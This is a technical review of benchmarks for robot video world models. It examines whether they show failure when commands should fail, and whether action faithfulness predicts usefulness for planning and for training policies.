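Real recordings avoid these problems but offer less control over the commands. Duan and colleagues recorded 335 test episodes for *WorldOracle*, including towels, poured water and drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail. Another 60 episodes show a learned policy controlling a real robot. These recordings cover more than clean demonstrations do, but each start has only one recorded action sequence, so they can't show how the correct future changes when only the action changes.

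Three models appear in all three robot benchmarks. The table shows how well they reproduced motion after training without WorldEcho's off-expert data. WorldOracle's score covers the positions of both the robot and the objects it handles.

| Model | WorldEcho, raw error (lower is better) | WorldSimProbe, global trajectories (higher is better) | WorldOracle, first 30 seconds (higher is better) | WorldOracle, full episode (higher is better) |
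|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.0266 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 0.0210 | 45.7 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos-3-Nano | 0.0572 | 46.2 | 67.4 | 25.3 |

The first two columns come from RoboTwin, and the last two from a real robot, the AgiBot G2. DreamDojo is best in WorldEcho and Ctrl-World in *WorldSimProbe*. In *WorldOracle*, Cosmos-3-Nano is best in the first 30 seconds, and Ctrl-World is best over full episodes of about two minutes. Each group trained its own versions of the models and measured motion differently. For instance, WorldEcho allows for delays, while *WorldSimProbe* doesn't. The first two columns disagree, so even results from the same simulator may not transfer. The difference between simulation and reality therefore can't explain all of the disagreement among the columns.

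Real recordings also reveal mistakes that a test of arm motion misses. Over full episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73.5 for the positions of the robot and objects but 60.3 for reaching the right physical result. On the policy's actions, GE-Sim 2.0 scored far higher than IRASim for positions, 79 to 52, but it scored 57 for results and IRASim scored 62, a difference within the margin of error.

When there is no recording or simulator to compare a command's result against, people can still mark visible faults. *DreamTrue* (2026) trains a scoring model on human annotations of defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction, then uses the score to improve rollouts under unusual actions. Such a score can penalise an object that moves before anything touches it, but it can't show whether a real push would have moved the object 10 cm instead of 4.

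A tester who needs results for a particular robot can use a simulator to find likely faults, then run a few commands of the same kinds on the real robot. These should include commands that experts would not choose, such as reaching beside the cup or closing the gripper too early. Repeating some of them several times from nearly the same start shows how much real outcomes vary, and a model's error matters only where it exceeds that variation.

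## Testing actions that should end in failure

If the gripper closes too early, the cup should stay on the table. A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show the robot picking it up anyway. This optimism bias hides a policy's mistakes during testing.

Yang and colleagues, who named the bias in May 2026, describe it as a product of two factors:

p(video | start, action) ∝ p_prior(video | start) × p_residual(video | start, action)

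How often a model shows success or failure depends on how likely each is given the scene alone and on the influence of the action. Suppose the odds of success are 19 to 1 given the scene alone, and the action divides those odds by 4. The odds are then 19 to 4, so the model shows success in 83% of its rollouts. Most rollouts would show failure only if the action divided the original odds by more than 19.

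The formula alone explains little, because it can describe any model: the second factor is whatever remains after dividing by the first. The claim that needs testing is that the second factor is weak when an action should fail. Yang and colleagues define the bias as

bias = E[Y(generated video) | the real outcome is failure]

where Y is 1 if the video shows the task succeeding and 0 if not. The bias is thus the share of failing actions for which the model shows success. Failure preservation is 1 minus the bias, so higher is better.

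### Six ways to spoil an action

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, MiraBench, takes a recorded action that succeeds, keeps the starting image and changes the commands. The changes below are for GR-1, a humanoid robot, and each percentage is the share of the episode affected.

| Perturbation | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | Halve the left-hand commands from 40% onwards | Object slips |
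| Premature release | Cut the left-hand commands to 2% of their value, 40–80% | Object falls on the way |
| Carry slip | Run the left-hand commands early by a quarter of the episode | Hand opens too soon |
| Contact oscillation | Add a three-cycle wobble to both arms, 25–70% | No stable grasp |
| Wrist tilt | Turn both wrists by 0.8 radians (46°), 15–85% | Misaligned grasp |
| Approach overshoot | Multiply the left-arm commands by 1.3, 10–75% | Hand misses the object |

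Each task gets the first two perturbations and one of the others. Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a sentence describing the same fault.

Yang and colleagues write that each change "necessarily prevents task completion", but they did not execute the changed commands to check. Four of the six changes affect only the left hand or arm, so they would not disturb an object held in the right hand.

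Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did execute the same six types of perturbation, using a robot arm in the LIBERO simulator. The table shows how many of 56 attempts failed at three levels of severity:

| Perturbation | Severity 0.4 | Severity 0.6 | Severity 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Premature release | 21 | 39 | 40 |
| Carry slip | 0 | 2 | 5 |
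| Contact oscillation | 8 | 13 | 30 |
| Wrist tilt | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| Approach overshoot | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Across all severities, 484 attempts failed and 1,196 still succeeded. On a real arm, with four of the types at severities of 0.6 and above, 107 of 140 attempts failed. MiraBench uses a severity of 0.5 on a different robot, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than these, but failure is clearly not guaranteed.

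If some of the changed actions would really succeed, a perfect model would show them succeeding, and MiraBench would count that as bias. At the LIBERO rate, a perfect model would score 29 out of 100 for failure preservation (484/1,680).

### Three levels and what the judge compares

MiraBench has three levels:

- Physics adherence: whether the object keeps its shape, material, size and colour, remains the same object after something hides it, and falls or slides plausibly.
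- Action following: whether the robot completes the task under the normal action, whether objects stay intact, and how much completion drops on less familiar episodes.
- Failure preservation: whether the model shows failure under the changed action.

Yang and colleagues checked their automatic judges, which mostly rely on one vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, against human ratings of 906 generated videos. They report agreement above 85%. They also report 16,704 human rating decisions, although the breakdown in their appendix adds up to 11,495. At the third level, the judge agreed with people on 87.8% of 294 videos. However, for Happy Horse, a commercial video generator, it found only a third of the cases that people had marked as biased. Agreement may also be lower on other kinds of action, as it was for the judge in *WorldSimProbe*.

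A more serious problem is that the third-level judge compares the normal and changed rollouts instead of checking for success. It looks at frames from the two side by side and judges whether the object is in the same general place or state. (For text models with a different visual style, it compares the general course of the action.) It does this at seven points in the last fifth of the video, and a majority of "same" answers counts as bias. The motor-command models generate 13 frames at a time, and in a clip of that length the seven points fall on only about three different frames.

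The score therefore counts two similar failures as optimism bias, and it counts a rollout that changes for an irrelevant reason as preserved failure. It is closer to an intervention test than to the formula for bias.

### Results for 12 configurations

The table gives MiraBench's scores for task completion under the normal action and for failure preservation. The last column is calculated from the formula and is not a MiraBench result. If changing the action had no effect, a model would succeed just as often under the failing action, so its failure preservation would be 100 minus its task completion.

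| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation | Formula score if the action has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 14 | 48.7 | 86 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 92 | 23.1 | 8 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 18 | 12.8 | 82 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 92 | 12.8 | 8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 68 | 17.5 | 32 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 54 | 15.4 | 46 |
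| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 30.8 | 24 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58 | 87.2 | 42 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92 | 56.4 | 8 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 56.4 | 4 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 46.2 | 30 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 35.9 | 0 |

The label "GR1" means that a model was trained further on GR-1 episodes, which Yang and colleagues describe as success-only. For DreamDojo 2B, this training raised task completion from 14 to 92 but lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that it improves "the wrong capability". They also conclude that using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem, since DreamDojo 14B scored 12.8 on failure preservation, compared with 48.7 for the 2B version.

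These scores need care because a model can score well by rarely completing anything. By the formula, the 14% model could get 86 without using the action. Its actual score of 48.7 is lower only because the judge compares rollouts instead of looking for success. The judge called 51.3% of its pairs the same. If the model completes 14% of these tasks, at most 14% of the pairs can be two successes, so at least 37% must be two similar failures, which aren't evidence of optimism.

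After the GR-1 training, the judge called 76.9% of pairs the same. Only 8% of the normal rollouts failed, so at least 69% of the pairs showed success under both actions. The trained model therefore shows far more false successes than the original, whose rate can't be much above 14% unless spoiling an action makes success more likely. But the trained model could still be more sensitive to the action. Switching from the normal to the failing action can lower the success rate by at most 14 percentage points for the original model and 23 for the trained one.

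These limits assume that the completion rates also hold for the episodes in the failure test, which may not be true. MiraBench's generalization score implies that the trained model completes only about 7% of tasks on less familiar episodes. The original model gets a perfect 100 for generalization because its completion rate on those episodes is no lower than its usual 14%, so a model that rarely completes tasks can do well on this score too.

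The comparison between the two original DreamDojo models is weak evidence about optimism, since both complete less than a fifth of their tasks. For the 14B model, at least 69% of the pairs were two similar failures. Its video may respond less to the action than the 2B model's, or the 2B model's video may change more for irrelevant reasons. The sample is also small. Nearly all the failure-preservation scores match fractions of 39 cases, which would be 13 episodes with three perturbations each. If so, the two GR-1 versions of DreamDojo preserved 9 and 5 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

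Scores for text models and motor-command models are not comparable, because the text often states the outcome. In one prompt, the robot releases an apple before it reaches the crate, whereas a motor-command model must infer this from the hand's joint commands. Other prompts describe a recovery, such as the overshoot prompt, in which the robot goes past the object "before correcting its position to grasp it". A text model that follows this prompt shows a successful grasp and may lose points for it.

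Wan 2.1's top score also needs checking against its normal rollouts. Yang and colleagues show a case where it fails even under the normal instruction, and they warn that a model can show low bias because it can't do the task. They argue that the three levels prevent this misreading, but the main results still give every model a failure-preservation score, even if it did poorly on the first two levels.

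### The pilot study and the claim about visual quality

Before building the benchmark, Yang and colleagues had people rate four models. The paper reports the results twice, with different numbers:

| Model | Bias, pilot table | Bias, appendix | Visual quality, pilot table | Visual quality, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Horse | 35.7% | 62.1% | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Wan 2.1 | 50.0% | 3.4% | 0.48 | 3.52 |
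| DreamDojo 14B | 15.0% | not given | 2.83 | not given |
| DreamDojo 2B | 23.3% | 83.3% | 1.80 | 2.20 |

These bias rates are too inconsistent to quote as measurements. The text of the pilot study gives 62.1% for Happy Horse, which matches the appendix but not the pilot's table. The appendix is also inconsistent, since it gives Wan 2.1 an overall bias of 3.4% but 20% for insufficient grip and 30% for premature release, the two perturbations that every task receives.

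When a model has two quality figures, they add up to 4, so one of the scales must be reversed. Wan 2.1 has the worst picture of the four models on the pilot's scale but the best of the three in the appendix.

MiraBench's data therefore don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that no visual-quality metric can separate an optimistic model from a faithful one. The main results include no FVD, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or human preference scores. In the pilot table, DreamDojo 14B has the best picture quality and the least bias, while Wan 2.1 has the worst picture quality and the most bias. This is evidence against the claim, but it is weak because the table covers only four models and its figures are unreliable.

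This fault should worsen the usual scores if the tester has recordings of the failures. If a model shows success for all of them, PSNR compares a cup on the shelf with a cup on the table, and FVD rises as it did for the always-left gripper. MiraBench can't make either comparison because nobody executed the changed actions, so there are no recordings of them.

Xu and colleagues recorded both outcomes on a real arm that moves a cup. They compared the end of each rollout with the two recordings, using the features of a frozen image encoder:

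s = distance to the recorded failure − distance to the recorded success

A positive s means that the rollout looks more like the success than the failure. Of 30 failing actions, s was positive for 27 with a model trained only on successful attempts and for 10 with a model also trained on failures. This visual comparison distinguished the models because it had a reference for each outcome.

Three people also judged the videos for 15 of the failing actions, without seeing the recordings. The majority saw success in 8 rollouts from the model before this additional training and in none from the model trained on failures. By the distance measure, the counts were 13 and 6, so it exaggerated the bias but ranked the models correctly.

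### Other evidence of the bias, and training on failures

Xu and colleagues also found the bias in Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how likely the task is to succeed. On the 484 verified LIBERO failures, its average value was nearly the same for the failing actions (0.601) as for the successful ones they came from (0.603).

They then added 242 verified failures to the training data, along with 580 changed actions that had still succeeded. The averages became 0.300 and 0.582. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, and to between 38% and 43% in three repeat runs. For a model trained further on the original data alone, it was 80%. But the model also wrongly marked more of the changed actions that had still succeeded as failures, 38% compared with 31% before.

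Assuming that every changed action fails makes successful and failing actions harder to tell apart. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 added examples as failures, the gap between the average values for successful and failing actions shrank from 0.282 to 0.103.

The results on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, show why a low bias means little by itself. The model gave only 2.5% of failing actions a value above 0.5, which would make its failure preservation 97.5. But it also gave more than 99% of successful actions a value of 0.5 or less, so it predicted failure for almost everything.

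Pairing a success and a failure from the same start encourages the model to use the action, just as an equal mix of cup and bowl commands would. In a matched comparison, 140 failures made by changing demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values, while 140 failures from a policy's own mistakes produced a gap of 0.014. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the pairing may not explain the whole difference.

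A model trained on failures still needs successes in its training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Happy Path* that a model learns how objects respond from failed contact, and how a grasped object stays in the hand from successful holding. *WorldGuide* (2026) gets its failures from disturbances in a simulator, which produce coarse errors such as knocked-over objects, and from partly trained policies, which produce near misses.

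*DreamTrue* found optimism when it compared success rates in generated video with those in a simulator, using 240 action sequences from four policies. For its baseline model, the relation was roughly

apparent success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

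In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the scene instead of the action. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where, in the simulator, a policy succeeds much more often in one scene than in the other. Seven world models understated this difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%, but only two models showed any drop, each of 20 points. The policy chooses new actions in response to the generated images, so this test doesn't isolate how a model responds to a fixed action.

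### Building a failure test

A tester can avoid most of MiraBench's problems with the following procedure:

1. Start from actions that succeed, and choose scenes in which the camera will see the outcome. *SplatWAM* (2026) selected 32 such starts for each of its tasks.
2. Change each action from a certain moment onwards, at several severities, and leave the earlier commands as they were.
3. Execute the original and the changed action from the same start, in a simulator or on the robot, and repeat them if the outcome varies. An action belongs in the failure set only if it fails every time. Keep the changed actions that always succeed as a separate set, to catch a model that shows failure whenever a movement looks unusual.
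4. Generate rollouts for both actions with the same starting frames, the same seed and no text that reveals the outcome. Make them long enough to show the result. Repeat with several seeds, because ordinary generation often misses failures that could happen, as *StressDream* (2026) reports.
5. Judge success in each video separately, without telling the judge which action produced it. Check the judge on recordings of real successes and failures. Where possible, use a measurement instead: *SplatWAM* counts a push as correct only if the cube moves at least half as far as it should.
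6. Report the success rate under both actions for the same starts, with the number of cases and a separate result for each type of failure.

The example below, with invented figures, shows why both rates are necessary:

| Model | Success shown, successful action | Success shown, failing action | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Optimistic | 100% | 90% | 10 |
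| Rarely completes a task | 14% | 14% | 86 |
| Nearly always shows failure | 2% | 2% | 98 |

The last two models score well on failure preservation, but their videos contain no information about which action will work. We can tell because the difference between the two success rates is zero for both models.

The number of cases also matters, because a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 39 independent cases and still about 10 with 100. Several perturbations of one episode are not independent, so adding new starting scenes helps more than adding perturbations of existing ones.

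## Whether action faithfulness predicts usefulness for planning and robot training

The tests so far compare a rollout with what the action would really have done. Developers usually care about something further on, namely whether the model helps a robot. Three practical tests measure that:

- Planning: the tester compares the robot's success rate with and without the model's help in choosing plans.
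- Ranking policies: the tester compares several policies' success rates inside the model with their real ones.
- Training policies: the tester measures a policy's success after it has learned from generated videos.

A model that ignores actions can't help with planning or rank policies, because it predicts the same futures for every plan and every policy. Suppose a policy proposes three plans, each with an independent 40% chance of working. A robot using a perfect model to choose among them succeeds 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. With a model that ignores actions, the robot chooses at random and still succeeds only 40% of the time.

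For robot training, the importance of action faithfulness depends largely on how each video gets its action label. If the label is the command given to the model and the model ignores commands, some videos will have the wrong label. But if 95% of commands are for the cup and 5% for the bowl, and the model generates cup and bowl videos in those same proportions regardless of the command, 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of videos still match their labels. A policy could gain more from the new lighting and object positions than it loses from the wrong labels. If an inverse dynamics model labels each video afterwards, the label describes the motion in the video, whether or not the generator followed a command.

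### Planning in four simulated tasks

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested planning in four closed-loop tasks, in which the robot acts, sees the real result and plans again.

| Task | Test cases | Plans per decision | What the videos are used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Recognition: identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle | 551 | 2 | Choosing moves and identifying the object |
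| Image-Goal Navigation: find the place shown in a photograph | 144 | 3 | Choosing moves |
| Embodied question answering: explore a home and answer a question about it | 184 | 3 | Choosing where to explore and answering |
| Manipulation: four robot-arm tasks, such as stacking cups | 200 | 5 | Choosing arm movements |

At each decision, a policy proposes candidate plans. Software translates them into the world model's input format, which may be text, a camera path or low-level actions. The world model generates a video for each plan, and a scorer picks the best plan. In Image-Goal Navigation, for example, each plan has up to five moves, and the robot carries out all but the last two before planning again.

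Zhang and colleagues tested several video generators, both as released and after further training on recorded actions and their outcomes. The table gives success rates in percent when a vision-language model proposes the plans.

| World model | Active Recognition | Image-Goal Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| SVD, as released | 57.7 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| SVD, further trained | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
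| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Wan2.1, further trained | 62.6 | 45.1 | not given |
| Cosmos-Predict2, as released | 55.4 | 36.8 | 44.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, further trained | 60.3 | 41.7 | 45.0 |
| Runway Gen4, as released | 64.8 | not given | not given |

They conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measure controllability as 1 − LPIPS, where LPIPS measures how different the predicted view looks from the true one. They measure visual quality by averaging the scores of two programs trained to predict which images people like. On Active Recognition, models with higher controllability had higher success rates, but high visual quality did not guarantee success.

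LPIPS measures control better here than it does for a robot arm, because the camera moves with the robot and a wrong turn changes the whole picture, not just a few pixels around a gripper. But LPIPS also gets worse when the picture is blurred or the furniture is wrong. The visual-quality score can't detect a wrong turn because it has no true view to compare against. The result therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that matching the true next view predicts success better than visual quality does.

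The further training also changed more than control. It taught the models what indoor scenes look like, and in the main results it gave them a 360-degree panorama as input instead of a front view. Zhang and colleagues trained front-view versions too, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the panorama on Active Recognition:

| World model | As released, front view | Further trained, front view | Further trained, panorama |
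|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 57.7 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 55.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the panorama for SVD and from the training for Wan2.1. Each rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Runway Gen4 had the highest success rate on Active Recognition even though it received only text, which doesn't fit well with the claim about control. Text may be precise enough for moves like "turn left". The task also uses the videos to identify the object, so a plausible view from another angle might help even if it doesn't match the planned move. Image-Goal Navigation would have been a better test of controllability because it uses the videos only to choose moves.

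In manipulation, the best gain with the vision-language model was 2 points, or four more successes in 200 attempts. When a 3D diffusion policy proposed the plans instead, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7% with the further-trained SVD and to 38.0% with Cosmos-Predict2. But adding a world model also adds a scorer that chooses among several plans, and a good scorer might reject bad plans without help from the video. A tester can check this by showing the scorer each plan with another plan's video. If the success rate doesn't fall, the robot wasn't benefiting from the model's response to the action.

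Zhang and colleagues also report that models in unfamiliar surroundings may ignore the action and predict what was common in training, which misleads the planner. They support this with example videos rather than a count of how often it happens, but it is consistent with the controlled tests of unfamiliar actions.

### Visual scores and usefulness in WorldArena

Shang and colleagues ran versions of all three tests in the RoboTwin simulator. Their overall video score closely matched human ratings. It had a correlation of 0.600 with success in training policies, but only a weak correlation (0.360) with success in planning.

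The training and planning tests covered six models and two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. For the training test, Shang and colleagues trained the same policy on 25 generated trajectories per task. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 attempts.

| Source of videos or plans | Trained policy, bottle | Trained policy, bell | Planning, bottle | Planning, bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
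| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| RoboMaster | 7 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| Vidar | 13 | 53 | 2 | 19 |
| WoW | 45 | 71 | 20 | 21 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15 | 41 | 12 | 20 |

Without task training, the policy succeeded 2% of the time on the bottle and 5% on the bell. Training on real data raised this to 77% and 66%. On the bell, data generated by WoW and RoboMaster gave slightly better results than real data, but the difference could be due to chance. On the bottle, data from every model gave far worse results than real data.

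These results show that a good overall video score doesn't guarantee a useful model. They provide little evidence about action faithfulness, because all six models received a written instruction instead of motor commands. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the actions from the video model's internal features. In the planning test, the model generated one future and the simulated robot carried out the actions decoded from it, without comparing candidate plans.

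The correlations are also very uncertain. If they rest on the six models in the table, the 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.95 for training and −0.6 to 0.9 for planning. The benchmark's own measures don't offer a clear alternative either. Across these models, the score for matching the recorded arm's path correlates at about 0.71 with the trained policies' average success but only 0.16 with planning success.

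The policy-ranking test did use models that accept actions. Shang and colleagues trained five policies on between 10% and 100% of the data and ran them inside CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict2.5. Success rates in CtrlWorld followed the simulator's more closely. CtrlWorld had worse image quality (0.35 against 0.45) but matched the recorded arm's path better (0.48 against 0.29), so a tester choosing by image quality would have picked the worse model for this job. However, the test compared only two models, and both overestimated success, as expected from the optimism bias.

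### Ranking policies in ProWorld

In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared policies' success rates in a world model with their success rates on a real robot. They used three policies and four tasks, which gave 12 pairs of rates. Their model, ProWorld, predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions, and returns both to the policy after each action. A vision-language model judged whether the generated rollouts succeeded.

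The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of pairs, as if the pairs were independent.

| World model | Correlation with real success | Rank correlation | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| ProWorld without failure data | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

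ProWorld's result is strong, but pooling different tasks can make a correlation misleadingly high. Suppose the average real success rates on four tasks are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and on each task one policy is 10 points below the average, one matches it and one is 10 points above. A world model that ignores actions, but shows each task succeeding at its average rate, gives all three policies the same predicted success rate on each task. Across the 12 policy-task pairs, its predictions still have a correlation of 0.94 with the real success rates. A tester should subtract each task's average from both the predicted and real rates before calculating the correlation. This model's predictions would then all be zero, so they would show no relationship with real performance.

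Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on real recordings of the target tasks, so it could have learned how hard each task is. The pooled correlation doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from learned task difficulty and how much from distinguishing between policies.

The comparison with the other two models has a different weakness. ProWorld differs from Ctrl-World in architecture and training data, and Ctrl-World doesn't return a predicted robot state. ProWorld also scored higher on the WorldArena benchmark for both image quality (45.8 against 42.4) and the arm's path (62.2 against 48.2). Choosing by either score would have led to the right model, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

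The version without failure data is a better comparison because only the failure data differs. Wang and colleagues made the failures by replaying successful trajectories in a simulator with the arm shifted slightly before the gripper closed. They kept a replay as a missed grasp only if the object hardly rose. These simulated failures made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

This barely changed the correlation, but it did reduce the overestimation of weak policies. The fitted lines, in percent, are

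without failure data: apparent success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41

with failure data: apparent success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

| Real success | Apparent success without failure data | Apparent success with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

A correlation misses this improvement because it doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor. The slope is more informative. Suppose a world model follows the policy's actions in a fraction f of rollouts and otherwise shows success at a fixed rate b, whatever the policy does. Then

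apparent success = f × real success + (1 − f) × b

When f = 0.5, the differences between policies are half as large, but the correlation on a single task is still 1 with enough rollouts. When a model ignores actions, f = 0, so the differences disappear and the line is flat.

On this reading, ProWorld ignored the policy in 24% of rollouts before the failure data was added and 18% after. These figures are only illustrative, because measurement error also flattens the line. The real success rates come from 200 trials, about 17 per pair, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 24 points.

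### Training on familiar and unfamiliar actions

*WorldSimProbe* tested whether more faithful models produce better training data. On one RoboTwin task, it collected expert trajectories and simulator-verified off-expert ones. Each world model generated its own videos of these trajectories from the same starting images and actions. The paper then trained policies on the generated videos and tested them on standard and unfamiliar trajectories.

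The main comparison covered three models. Success rates on standard trajectories were similar, at 78% to 86%, but on unfamiliar trajectories they were 53% with videos from Ctrl-World, 34% with BWM and 21% with Cosmos-3-Nano. A supplement added three more models, and the table lists the results for all six next to each model's score for reproducing borrowed arm motions across RoboTwin.

| Model that generated the videos | Global trajectories | Policy success, standard | Policy success, unfamiliar |
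|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 64.4 | 89% | 53% |
| Ctrl-World | 51.1 | 83% | 53% |
| IRASim | 49.4 | 86% | 40% |
| Cosmos-3-Nano | 46.2 | 78% | 21% |
| DreamDojo | 45.7 | 81% | 22% |
| BWM | 45.5 | 86% | 34% |

The rank correlation between faithfulness and policy success is about 0.75 for unfamiliar trajectories and 0.41 for standard ones. Wrong action labels would explain this difference. When a model shows the expert's usual motion under an unusual command, the policy learns to connect that motion with the wrong command.

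Still, a rank correlation of 0.75 among six models could be chance. BWM and Cosmos-3-Nano have nearly equal faithfulness scores but differ by 13 points on unfamiliar trajectories. *WorldSimProbe* reports that BWM was the more faithful of the two in the training study itself, which suggests that faithfulness on the task at hand may predict usefulness better than an average over many tasks. The experiment covers only one task, and the paper calls it a case study. Training another policy on the simulator's own videos of the same actions would show how much using generated videos reduces success.

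### WorldSync's trials on real robots

The trials by Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the link between action faithfulness and usefulness in the real world. They compared WorldSync with a version of CtrlWorld that was trained on expert demonstrations and had larger errors on WorldEcho. For each task, both started from the same policy and had the same limits on data collection and generation.

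Each round of improvement works as follows:

1. The current policy attempts the task, and the world model trains further on the successes and failures.
2. The policy acts inside the world model to generate new rollouts.
3. One filter removes rollouts that show too little progress on the task, and another removes those whose motion fits the commands poorly.
4. The policy trains on its own successes, the remaining generated rollouts and expert demonstrations.

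Cup stacking had two rounds and the other real-robot tasks had one. The table gives the number of successes in 25 trials.

| Task | Initial policy | After training with CtrlWorld | After training with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cups | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Pack and tape a box | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Move bread from a toaster | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| Put two pens in a holder | 18 | 16 | 22 |
| Total out of 100 | 59 | 61 | 78 |

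WorldSync finished 12 to 24 percentage points ahead on each task. With 25 trials per task, 12 points is only three trials, so no single difference is convincing on its own. Across all tasks, WorldSync had 78 successes against 61, a gap that would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. That calculation accounts for chance in the trials but not in training, which could also make one policy better than another.

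In a simulated bin-dumping task, the policy's success rate across 100 test scenes rose from 52% to 65% with WorldSync and to 57% with CtrlWorld. The difference between the two models again favors WorldSync, but it is small enough to be chance.

The cause of WorldSync's advantage is unclear because the model learned from a wider range of actions than CtrlWorld, started from a different video generator and had extra training signals. On WorldEcho, wider data alone closed more than half of the gap between CtrlWorld's raw trajectory error and WorldSync's 0.0176. The policy trials did not include that version of CtrlWorld, so they can't show whether the data was enough. WorldSync also had better visual scores than the expert-trained CtrlWorld, with a PSNR of 21.42 against 19.41 dB and an FVD of 47.0 against 113.6, so a tester who relied on those scores would have chosen the same model.

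The filters also make the results harder to interpret. In the first round of the simulated task, 553 of WorldSync's 3,000 rollouts passed both filters, compared with 452 of CtrlWorld's, which Chen and colleagues treat as evidence that WorldSync is the better model. But the second filter measures rotation errors relative to the median for the same model's rollouts, so its pass rates only partly reflect differences between the models. It passed 49.6% of the WorldSync rollouts that reached it and 47.0% of CtrlWorld's. In the second round, it passed a slightly larger share of CtrlWorld's. Most of WorldSync's lead came from the filter for task progress, which a model can pass by showing success that the commands wouldn't produce.

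In an earlier attempt without this filtering, Chen and colleagues reproduced an existing training method with CtrlWorld on a task that involved rotating a QR code. The policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and 14% after two, so adding variety with generated videos doesn't always help. The faults they found in generated rollouts included distorted arms, disappearing grippers and motion that didn't follow the commands. In one example from the bin task, the video shows the robot lifting and emptying a cup, while the same commands in the simulator leave the cup standing. They didn't measure how much each fault contributed to the decline.

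### Changing faithfulness and nothing else

None of these studies varied action faithfulness alone, but a tester could do so with a single model. In a chosen share of rollouts, the tester replaces the supplied actions with a sequence the robot has executed from a similar start. The label, or the policy being tested, stays the same. Each replacement should last the entire rollout, because switching between sequences would make the arm jerk and lower the visual quality.

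If the replacements are as varied as the original actions and occur in the same proportions for each kind of scene, the overall mix of videos hardly changes, so FVD and human preference should stay about the same. When every action is replaced, the model ignores the actions it is given but keeps its usual picture quality.

Running the practical tests with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the actions replaced would then show how much each use depends on faithfulness. The success rate in planning should fall towards that of choosing a plan at random, and the slope in policy ranking should fall in proportion to the share replaced. There is no such prediction for training, where a policy that improves as much at 100% as at 0% is benefiting from visual variety, and one that gets worse is learning from false consequences. The training test needs several policies at each level, because two training runs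 on the same videos can differ by as much as the effect being measured.
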